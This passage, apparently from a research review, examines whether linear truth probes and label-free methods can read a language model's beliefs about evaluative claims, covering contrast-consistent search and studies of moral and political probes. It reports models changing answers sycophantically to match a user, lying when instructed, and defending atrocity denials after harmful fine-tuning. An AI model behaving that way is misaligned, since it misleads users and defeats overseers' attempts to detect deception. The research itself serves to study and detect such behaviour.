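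Later work explained much of the 2023 failure on negated statements and found a fix. As Jayabahu summarises it, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in 2024 that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In a toy model, the activations are (t, t·s), where t encodes whether the statement is true and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The two activations are equal on affirmative statements, so the weights (0.5, 0.5) recover t exactly. On a true negated statement, such as "Zagreb is not in Japan", the activations are (1, −1) and those weights give 0. If the training set also includes negated statements, only the weights (1, 0) fit. The 2023 failures are therefore a reason to choose training statements carefully, but no longer a strong reason to think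 that a truth direction can't cover negation.

But the repair doesn't separate truth from assent, because assent also reverses when a statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the earlier example would still leave t and a equal in every training statement.

### Consistency in place of labels

A method that needs no labels looks attractive if nobody can label research claims as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed one called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a direction in the activations that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, as a measure of truth should.

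The method starts from contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher records the model's activations once with the answer "Yes" added and once with "No". The activations differ partly because the final words differ and partly, Burns and colleagues hoped, because one answer is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final words, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". If ending in "Yes" adds 5 to some activation for every question, the subtraction removes that 5.

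They then train a linear probe with a sigmoid to give each half of a pair a score, p(yes) or p(no), and to minimise the average over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The first term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, so the second term adds a cost unless one of the two scores is close to 0. For the question "Is debate a promising way to supervise models more capable than their judges?", some possible scores have these losses:

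| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite verdicts on debate but have the same loss. In the third row, a moderate opinion has 16 times the loss of a confident one, even if the moderate one is well calibrated. So training pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and there's no reason to read a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance. Burns and colleagues describe the second term as the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. An expressivist denies that "debate is promising" is either true or false. Burns and colleagues restricted the method to questions with well-defined answers and list questions without clear-cut answers as future work.

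The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe that gets every answer backwards can score as well on it as one that gets them all right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate. They suggest settling the question without labels by combining two statements that get opposite verdicts. One of the two must be false, so "both are true" must be false, and the verdict on that combined statement shows which end means "false". But a probe that tracks the model's assent rather than truth would give the same result, since a model that endorses one claim and rejects another should also reject the two joined by "and".

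Averaged over ten datasets and five models from 2022 or earlier, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the best version of simply asking the models and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers in front of the questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the method does more than copy the model's output. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, which makes the test harder to interpret.

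### A perfect loss for any set of verdicts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is compatible with any verdicts at all. Sort the questions into "yes" and "no" however you like, and let h be 1 for a question in the "yes" group and 0 for one in the "no" group. Then define a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

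[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

and the second is min[h, 1 − h]², which is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. With ten research claims there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort them into promising and unpromising, including sorting them by tossing a coin, and each has a probe with zero loss.

Under a corrected loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, their second theorem shows that a probe's loss does not change if each score p is replaced with 1 − p on any chosen questions. For example, scores of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have a loss of 0.02. So a probe's loss does not depend on whether its verdicts are right.

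These theorems show only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe might not be able to compute them, and training might not find them. Linearity is less of a limit when a probe has more weights than training questions, because it then mostly restricts the probe's outputs on new questions. In that case, whether training finds the probe that tracks truth depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and on the prompt and the training procedure.

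### Alice's opinion of film reviews

Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022. With an ordinary prompt, the method found a probe that was good at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then added to the prompt a randomly chosen opinion of each review from Alice, a character described as an expert whose answers everybody copies. The resulting probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Clustering and principal component analysis, two simpler methods without labels, gave the same result.

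Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, gave Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times. In a subtler version with Chinchilla, the prompt said that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the probes gave her answer on texts about companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

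Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that two explanations fit the film review results equally well. The probes may read a belief that the model attributes to Alice, or they may only detect whether the word at the end of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matches the word in Alice's opinion. In both cases, the scores are consistent and confident but measure something other than truth. The same could happen with a research claim, because a prompt about debate could easily mention that a well-known researcher likes it.

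When contrast-consistent search finds truth, its success probably comes mostly from the contrast pairs, which make truth stand out on easy questions. The tests count the better of two readings, so even a useless probe can't score below 50%, and on some easy datasets, probes with random weights and no training averaged about 75%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use an untrained probe as the baseline. The main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations, which can be found without the loss, does nearly as well as contrast-consistent search. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent feature, the difference between the two endings, and that the method then relies on the next most prominent feature being knowledge. For a sentence about debate, that feature could easily be approval, or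 how fashionable the idea is.

### What the critics and their readers disputed

In an Alignment Forum post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimate a greater than 95% chance that contrast-consistent search won't directly help to implement alignment strategies. They estimate a 70% chance of the same for the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency.

In another experiment, the researchers added "banana" to the end of both halves of some pairs and "shed" to both halves of the rest, and many of the probes sorted the questions by that word. A reader asked how these probes could have a low loss. A probe that simply detected "banana" would give both halves of a banana pair a score of 1, for a loss of 2, the worst possible.

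The researchers answered that the probe detects a combination of answer and word. It scores 1 for "yes" with "banana" and for "no" with "shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. Each pair then gets opposite scores, and the verdict is "yes" exactly when the word is "banana". Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this feature, because half of the "yes" sentences and half of the "no" sentences have it. Further normalisation to remove such combinations could also remove truth, because truth is also a combination, of "yes" or "no" with the correct answer to the question.

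The reader found it surprising that a model would encode such combinations along separate directions. Farquhar and colleagues said they had seen this in unpublished plots, but were only speculating that it happens in other contexts. The mechanism is therefore uncertain, but the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

They also built a set of propositions in which a political stance went along with mistaken beliefs, expecting the probes to pick up the beliefs of people with that stance, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They still thought their hypothesis was probably right (most of them put it at 90 to 95%, one at 75%), and listed a weak model, a bug and poor generalisation among the possible explanations. Their evidence that probes pick up someone else's opinion therefore comes from prompts that describe that person's views, and is weaker for opinions a model might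 have absorbed in training.

Another reader objected to the whole search for the model's own knowledge. Chinchilla had learned only to predict human text, so on this view the closest thing it has to knowledge is an average of human opinion, before it adjusts for whoever is writing. For ordinary facts, there is a decent reply. If a story says that some children expect to find cookies in the kitchen but their father has eaten them all, a model has to keep track of both what happened to the cookies and what the children believe in order to predict the next lines. The same reply applies to part of the claim "debate is promising", because text about debate eventually reports how experiments turned out, and a model that predicts it well has a reason to represent those results. But the claim also depends on how much to value a method that works for a while and then fails, and no later text reveals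 the correct answer to that. For that part, an average of what people have written may be all there is to find.

### What consistency can show about an evaluative claim

A consistency test can show that a probe's scores are not probabilities. If a probe gives 0.8 to "debate is promising" and 0.7 to "debate is not promising", the two scores can't both be probabilities that the sentences are true, whatever "promising" means and whoever's standard applies. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the scores are probabilities of truth, because opinions can be consistent too, as Alice's were.

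For expert verdicts, a probe could even fail the test and still be measuring its target correctly. Suppose three experts judge whether the evidence for debate is good and whether the problem it addresses is important, and each calls debate promising only if both are true:

| | Evidence is good | Problem is important | Debate is promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
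| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A probe that perfectly predicted the majority's verdicts would therefore give inconsistent answers. Training it to be consistent would make it a worse measure of what most experts think.

To find out which target a consistent score follows, a researcher has to change one candidate while keeping the others fixed, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice. For debate, the researcher could give the model the same experimental results twice, once with a prominent expert praising the approach and once with the same expert dismissing it. The score could reasonably move somewhat, since an expert's opinion is evidence. But if it went from 0.9 to 0.1, it would mostly be measuring the expert's opinion.

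## Experiments with truth probes on statements outside plain fact

Researchers have tried truth probes on moral verdicts, fiction, invented cities, flattering lies and the beliefs of historical characters. Of these, moral verdicts are the most similar to research judgments. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether probes trained on facts also work on moral verdicts in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

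### Moral verdicts among five kinds of truth

They trained probes on five kinds of statement and tested each probe on the other four kinds as well as its own.

| Kind | Example that counts as true |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information |

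Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds, about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. For the empirical ones, Ying and colleagues asked it for basic, widely known facts that were uncontroversial and easy to verify, then removed ambiguous statements by hand. The ethical items came from ETHICS, an existing dataset of everyday moral situations. The researchers kept 4,000 items shorter than 100 characters. In each, a user describes an action and the model replies either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". A reply presumably counts as true if it agrees with the dataset's label, which follows what people generally recognise as ethical.

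In this format, a correct reply can be about a nasty action or a nice one, so a probe that only measured how pleasant the action sounds would do badly.

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B, released by Meta in 2024. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. So a probe trained only on facts like the boiling point of water will usually give "This is wrong" a higher score after a bad action than after a good one, and a probe trained only on moral verdicts can sort true facts from false ones. The researchers chose the layer and probe settings with the best average transfer, which probably makes the results look a little better than they would on a new model.

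### Lies that the probes missed

The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding a short biography of a user, such as someone with a PhD from Berkeley, who believed a particular option was correct. In 8.5% of cases the model changed its answer to match the user's. The researchers paired each of these cases with a control that had the same question and biography, but in which the user favoured the model's original answer.

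A probe that measured the model's assent would score about 0.5 on these pairs, because the model agrees with the user in both halves, while a probe that tracked the model's original answer would score close to 1. The result therefore fits assent fairly well. Some of these answers also may not have been lies. If a physics professor says the answer is D, D becomes more likely, and the model gave way less often when it had been more confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions where the model had given its first answer more than 50% probability, but a model that starts at 60% can still change its mind for good reasons. This is a problem for research claims because a user who opens with "I've worked on debate for ten years and I think it's promising" creates the same situation, and a probe trained on facts probably couldn't tell sincere agreement from flattery.

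For the second kind, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted a *true* statement as the lie, because it goes against what the user asked for. That labelling is disputable, but the result is informative either way. Under these labels, a probe that followed literal truth would score near 0 and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1, but the factual probes scored near neither. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the five ordinary kinds scored about 0.28, so it usually ranked a false statement above a true one.

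Chat training seems to contribute to the first failure. In two Llama models, probes trained on four of the kinds (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one. In two Qwen models, this drop appeared only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large weights. A probe checked on one version of a model may therefore need checking again after further training.

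### What a general truth direction would prove

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, including both kinds of lie, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one kind of statement fails to find it.

However, a single direction can classify every kind of statement even if the model doesn't represent truth in general. Suppose a model encodes the truth of statements about cities in its first activation and the correctness of moral verdicts in its second, and each activation stays at 0 for the other kind of statement. The weights (1, 1) classify both kinds perfectly, but a probe trained only on cities would learn (1, 0) and give every moral verdict a score of 0. Transfer from facts to ethics is therefore better evidence of a shared representation than the success of joint training.

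Steering gave some support to the patchwork picture. On 1,024 factual questions, the researchers measured how much higher a log-probability Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer than a wrong one of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and using only factual questions favours directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be a sum of specific ones, in which case it could be useful for monitoring a model even though the model doesn't rely on it.

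They also erased from the activations everything a linear probe could use to classify one kind of statement, then retrained probes on the other kinds. Each new probe still worked on the kind it was trained on, but transferred to only some of the others. An optimisation fitted to the results attributed most of the shared structure to directions common to three to six datasets, such as one set shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements. That single grouping from a fitted model is weak evidence that the language model treats moral verdicts more like rules than like reports about the world.

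The transfer results also showed how misleading the usual way of comparing probes can be. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of weights, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues weighted it by Σ, the matrix describing how the activations vary together in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Suppose two probes have weights w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), and the first activation has a variance of 100 while the second has a variance of 1. The plain cosine between the probes is 0, but the variance-weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, because the probes differ only in their weight on the activation that hardly varies. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, and the plain cosine explained 56%. Computing the weighted cosine for claims that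 research is promising would be useful, but w_B has to come from a probe trained on labelled claims of that kind.

### Invented places and fictional ones

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad study what probes do with statements that are neither true nor false. They sort statements by how much support they have in what a model learned in training. A statement counts as true if its support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements in the neither category used made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

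Most earlier probes have a single axis from true to false, so they have to place a statement about Staakess somewhere between the two or, worse, at one end. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, one for each class, and combined their scores into three probabilities. Their probes also examine every token of a statement, because the evidence may appear at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and weaken before the full stop.

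They then applied conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate. In a simple version, the researcher sets aside some labelled statements, notes the probability the probe gave to each correct label, and finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. Say it is 0.4. For a new statement, the method returns every label with a probability of at least 0.4:

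| True | False | Neither | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | true |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | true, neither |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | none |

A set with two labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means that the statement looks unlike anything in the labelled data. On average, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes that new statements come from the same source as those set aside for calibration, so a probe calibrated on statements about cities has no guarantee for debate statements. Evaluative claims have no agreed labels to use for calibration.

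Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal in the models, distinct from those for truth and falsehood. They also found that the truth and falsehood signals weren't symmetric, and that common probing methods were sometimes less accurate than asking the model.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" to mean that the model has too little support for either side, so the third signal isn't a detector for claims that lack a truth value. "Stealing is wrong" has a lot of support in human writing, so it would count as true under this definition, although an expressivist would say it is neither. They mention contested claims as one kind of "neither" statement, but their datasets contain none.

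Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same 16 models and probing method to test how much the boundary between true and not true depends on how such statements are labelled. They first trained a probe with every neither statement labelled "not true". Then they moved one group at a time into the "true" class, retrained the probe and counted how many of its verdicts changed. Moving the statements with invented names changed up to 40% of the verdicts, with the largest changes for word definitions. Moving fictional statements, such as one that places Bikini Bottom (the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob) in the Pacific Ocean, changed at most 8.2%.

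Dies and colleagues think the difference comes from familiarity, since models have read about Bikini Bottom but not about made-up cities. Spelling is another possible cause. In their data, the invented names have nearly the same letter patterns as real ones and the fictional names don't, so a probe may be able to use those patterns to separate the fictional statements.

The two research groups also label fiction differently. Ying and colleagues label "Peter Pan can fly" as true, and factual probes classify it the same way. Dies and colleagues label a statement about Bikini Bottom as not true, and a probe can learn that too. The activations therefore seem to support either use of the word "true", and the researcher's labels determine which one the probe learns. Both studies of statements that are neither true nor false used invented entities, and Dies and colleagues added fiction and random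 noise. Neither study included a value judgment, so they don't show how a probe would classify "debate is promising".

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

Judging whether debate is promising takes several steps, including reading the evidence, forecasting and weighing outcomes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes have trouble with far simpler multi-step questions. One task asks whether exactly two of two listed cities are in France, which the model can settle by checking each city. Another lists five cities, so the model also has to count. A probe trained on the first task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the second, although a probe trained directly on the second reached 0.82. Probes also worked on arithmetic problems with one operation but got much worse with two or three.

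The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, so results might be better with much larger models. Even so, the gap between 0.57 and 0.82 shows that a model can encode whether a statement is correct in a way that a probe trained on easier statements does not detect.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and it handled them well only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the mixture of truth and negation described by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler is a stage in the model's processing, which the earlier study observed because it looked at layer 12.

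Instructions also changed the probes. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones by plain cosine, and the old probes did much worse at some layers. But probes trained on one-step arithmetic did better on simple facts with the instruction, averaging 1.0 at layer 25 instead of 0.96. If this carries over to research claims, the model may encode "debate is promising" differently in a literature review than after a user asks for a verdict.

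Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a premise placed before a statement can also change the probe's score for that statement. This isn't necessarily a fault if the premise is evidence, such as a report of failed experiments on debate.

### Characters from the past

Role-play offers a cleaner way to separate what a model says from what its activations encode. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller Qwen model play 15 historical characters, ten real people and five typical figures of an era. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Both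 sets are false, so any difference in a truth probe's scores must come from something other than whether the statements are true.

A prompt describing the character was enough to make the model identify itself as that person every time, but a truth probe's scores hardly changed. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. After they fine-tuned the larger model on 300 in-character answers per character, scores for the era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. These beliefs then scored 0.43, which suggests that they started at about 0.38, and false statements that nobody in the era believed scored nearly the same. The probe's zero point seems to shift with the kind of sentence or prompt, which is a good reason to distrust a single score for a research claim.

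When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" and added that many experts disagree, the fine-tuned model stood by the false beliefs of its character's era only 14% of the time. It often gave them up while staying in character.

Two other kinds of training had deeper effects. One trained the model to answer according to a short written constitution of the character's outlook and to describe itself in the character's voice. The model then defended the era's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. The other produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, here mostly bad medical advice, behaves badly in general. Scores for false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

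The statements whose probe scores rose most after the harmful training included denials of atrocities, which are factual claims, and endorsements of the people responsible, which are evaluative. Sturgeon and colleagues labelled both as false. The probe's scores on evaluative statements therefore moved when training changed what the model was willing to endorse. A realist could say that the model had acquired false moral beliefs, and an expressivist that its attitudes had changed and the probe had detected them.

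Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for a direction separating false statements that people of the era believed from those they rejected. Its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003, which they take as evidence that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the character would say. But Ying and colleagues found plain cosines near 0 even between probes that transferred to each other almost perfectly, so a weighted cosine or a transfer test would be more convincing. The better evidence is that the probe scores barely moved while the character's answers changed completely. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

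### Checks on the probe itself

A probe can score well on held-out statements by detecting something other than the property a researcher cares about. Selectivity is one of a few checks that can catch this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its score from the real one. If the real labels give 0.90 and the random ones 0.65, at most 0.25 can reflect the property. Truth probes can also be tested on statements labeled neither true nor false, since a selective probe shouldn't give confident verdicts on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that existing probes often did, and that some gave confident verdicts after only "the city of", before the sentence contained a claim.

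A second check is to vary the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. Noël studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is taking a test, which are built by subtracting average activations, as in mass-mean probing. He kept the task text identical and tried 36 combinations of framing. Directions built from the same framing but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings averaged about 0.37. Larger models appeared more aware of tests under one framing and less aware under another. Truth probes may be more stable, since their labels don't depend on a framing that the researcher invents. But a researcher building a probe for "promising" would still have to choose among wordings such as "worth funding", "important" and "likely to work", and a result that held for only one of these would mostly reflect the choice of wording.

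A third test uses compound sentences. Probes trained on simple facts also work on statements joined by "and" or "or", though *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that they did better with "and" in Llama-3.1-8B. Many research claims contain an implicit "or", because an approach can be promising for any of several reasons.

### Two readings of the ethical result

Probes trained on facts also worked on moral verdicts, perhaps because the model has a general notion of a correct answer that covers whatever standard applies, whether that is geography, the plot of *Peter Pan* or common morality. The probes' success on fiction supports this explanation, since no fact about the world makes it true that Peter Pan can fly.

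Or perhaps uncontroversial moral verdicts carry the same cues as uncontroversial facts. Ying and colleagues chose statements that nearly everybody accepts or rejects, so correctness, general acceptance and the model's assent would all give nearly the same labels, which is the aliasing problem again. In a LessWrong discussion of *how well do truth probes generalise*, a commenter made a similar point about facts. Probes trained on pairs of facts joined by "and" had generalised surprisingly well, and the commenter wondered whether the pairs helped narrow the direction down to truth rather than "correct statement of factual recall".

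The crudest cues, such as pleasant words, are an unlikely explanation given the format of the ethical items. The results do not clearly distinguish correctness from acceptance or assent, though the failure on sycophantic answers is slight evidence for assent.

An experiment could separate correctness from general acceptance by changing which verdict is correct while keeping the action, the reply and public opinion the same. For example, the prompt could describe a chess club that judges conduct only by its own rules, and say that a player accepted a lift home from her opponent. The rules would forbid this in half the prompts and allow it in the other half, and the reply would always be "This is wrong". Most people would see nothing wrong with the lift, so a probe that measures general acceptance should give the reply a low score in both halves. The researcher also needs cases in which the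 model gets the rules wrong. A user who confidently insists on the mistaken verdict can provoke these errors.

| Rules | Model endorses "This is wrong" | Score if the probe measures correctness | If it measures assent | If it measures general acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the lift | yes | high | high | low |
| Forbid the lift | no | high | low | low |
| Allow the lift | yes | low | high | low |
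| Allow the lift | no | low | low | low |

The probe should be trained only on plain facts, with its layer and settings chosen on facts too, since tuning it on moral verdicts would spoil the test. If the scores followed the rules in the prompt, that would support using the probe on claims judged against stated criteria, such as "debate meets this funder's criteria". The researcher could then delete the rules and use actions on which the model and most people disagree. The replies would no longer have agreed correct labels, but the scores would still show whether the probe tracks what the model agrees with or what most people think.

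## Experiments with probes for moral and political judgment

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts also worked on easy moral verdicts. Other researchers have built probes directly from moral or political material. They all needed a standard from outside the model, such as crowd workers' verdicts or a politician's party, to train or score their probes. That makes it fairly clear what these probes measure, but less clear whether they also reveal the model's own view, meaning the verdict it would itself give and act on rather than one it attributes to other people.

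### A wellbeing direction found without labels

Ying and colleagues took their moral items from the ETHICS dataset. Its section on utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The correct answers are based on human judgments about which scenario a typical person in the United States would find more pleasant.

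Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, looked for pleasantness in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. They put each pair of scenarios into a prompt, swapped the order, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The subtraction cancels anything that doesn't depend on the order, such as a number recording that the text is about toothbrushes. A number that is +1 when the more pleasant scenario comes first and −1 when it comes second leaves a difference of +2 or −2. The researchers then took the direction along which these differences varied most, and used labels only to tell which end meant "more pleasant".

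A single direction in the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 picked the pleasanter scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, reached 74.6% after training on all the labelled ETHICS training data. Freire and colleagues tried 14 embedding models and seven prompts, and 73.7% was the best result, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. The same prompt could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

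The result depended heavily on the dataset's design. The two toothbrush scenarios differ in almost nothing except pleasantness, so pleasantness is plausibly the main direction of variation. Two research proposals usually differ in subject, method and cost as well as promise, and the main direction could reflect any of these.

### Scores for harmful and safe statements

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. This label-free method rewards opposite scores for the two halves of a contrast pair. For example, the safe statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is paired with a harmful claim that women are too emotional to lead. Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with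 "No", which gives four scores per pair: s₊ and s₋ for the safe statement, and h₊ and h₋ for the harmful one.

The researchers measured contradiction by

C = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

which is high if the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both. With s₊ = 0.92, s₋ = 0.08, h₊ = 0.14 and h₋ = 0.86, C is about 0.20. If the probe agrees with both, at 0.85 and 0.88, C rises to about 0.77. But swapping the safe and harmful scores leaves C unchanged, so a probe that consistently favoured the harmful statements would look just as coherent.

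Sadiekh and colleagues checked whether the probe sorted the statements correctly. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 62.5% in 52% of layers and reached 75% in 28%. In smaller models, it exceeded 62.5% in 19% of layers and reached 75% in 1.6%. Since guessing gives 50%, the separation is moderate even in the larger models.

A control experiment made the result more convincing. In one dataset, where opposites were formed by adding "not", the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed average contradiction by 0.32, whereas switching from negated pairs to reworded ones changed it by only 0.07. The probe was therefore responding at least partly to the meaning of "not".

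Sadiekh and colleagues decided which statements were harmful. The safe statement about women is also true, widely accepted and probably what a chat model would say, so the probe could be detecting any of these properties. They describe their measures as signs of internal alignment, but a model could get the same scores by accurately representing what people find offensive, without sharing their disapproval.

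### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization also gets verdicts without human labels, but it is not a probe because it uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

The algorithm starts by labelling a few claims at random as true or false. It then adds claims and changes labels, looking for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

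Σ log P(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

combined with a penalty for contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The algorithm keeps a change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

Here is an invented case with four claims about manners:

| How the claims are labelled | Probability of each label, given the other three | Score |
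|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern manners | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| A strict Victorian's manners | 0.85 | −0.65 |
| Coin tosses | 0.50 | −2.77 |

The algorithm easily rejects the coin tosses. It also rejects the Victorian's opinions, which are coherent, but only because this model predicts modern manners slightly more easily. With claims about research, "experts would call this promising" and "this idea is fashionable" might both be easy patterns to predict, and the algorithm would then choose the more prominent one.

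Alizadeh and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters before chat training. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, the algorithm's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time, which was better than asking the chat versions of the same models directly. Training a model on these labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

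Results on ETHICS depended on the kind of judgment. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%, but on the utilitarian pairs it rose only from 49% to 60%. Even Llama-3.1-70B reached only 82% on those pairs. In one pair, the task is to decide whether it is more pleasant to play hide-and-seek with a younger brother who giggles throughout or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. Deciding whether research is promising seems closer to this kind of comparison than to recognising that it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat.

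The human labels also came from selected people and selected questions. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of what is right. The short ETHICS scenarios came from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and ambiguous items were discarded. Most evaluative research claims are contested, and contested claims had little chance of being included.

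A third benchmark shows how easily fact and value get mixed. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, and counts a failure whenever a model doesn't affirm a group's rights. The algorithm failed on 4.1% of the statements, compared with about 12% for the models without it and 10% for their chat versions. But one statement is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that called this false might be denying the right or accurately describing North Korean practice. All the models did better when the statements said "should have the right".

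### Directions for kinds of moral concern

Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe for each concern, mainly on the small open model OLMo-2 1B. Each training pair consisted of a sentence that raised the concern and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from handwritten examples, so the labels reflect how Claude interprets concerns such as loyalty.

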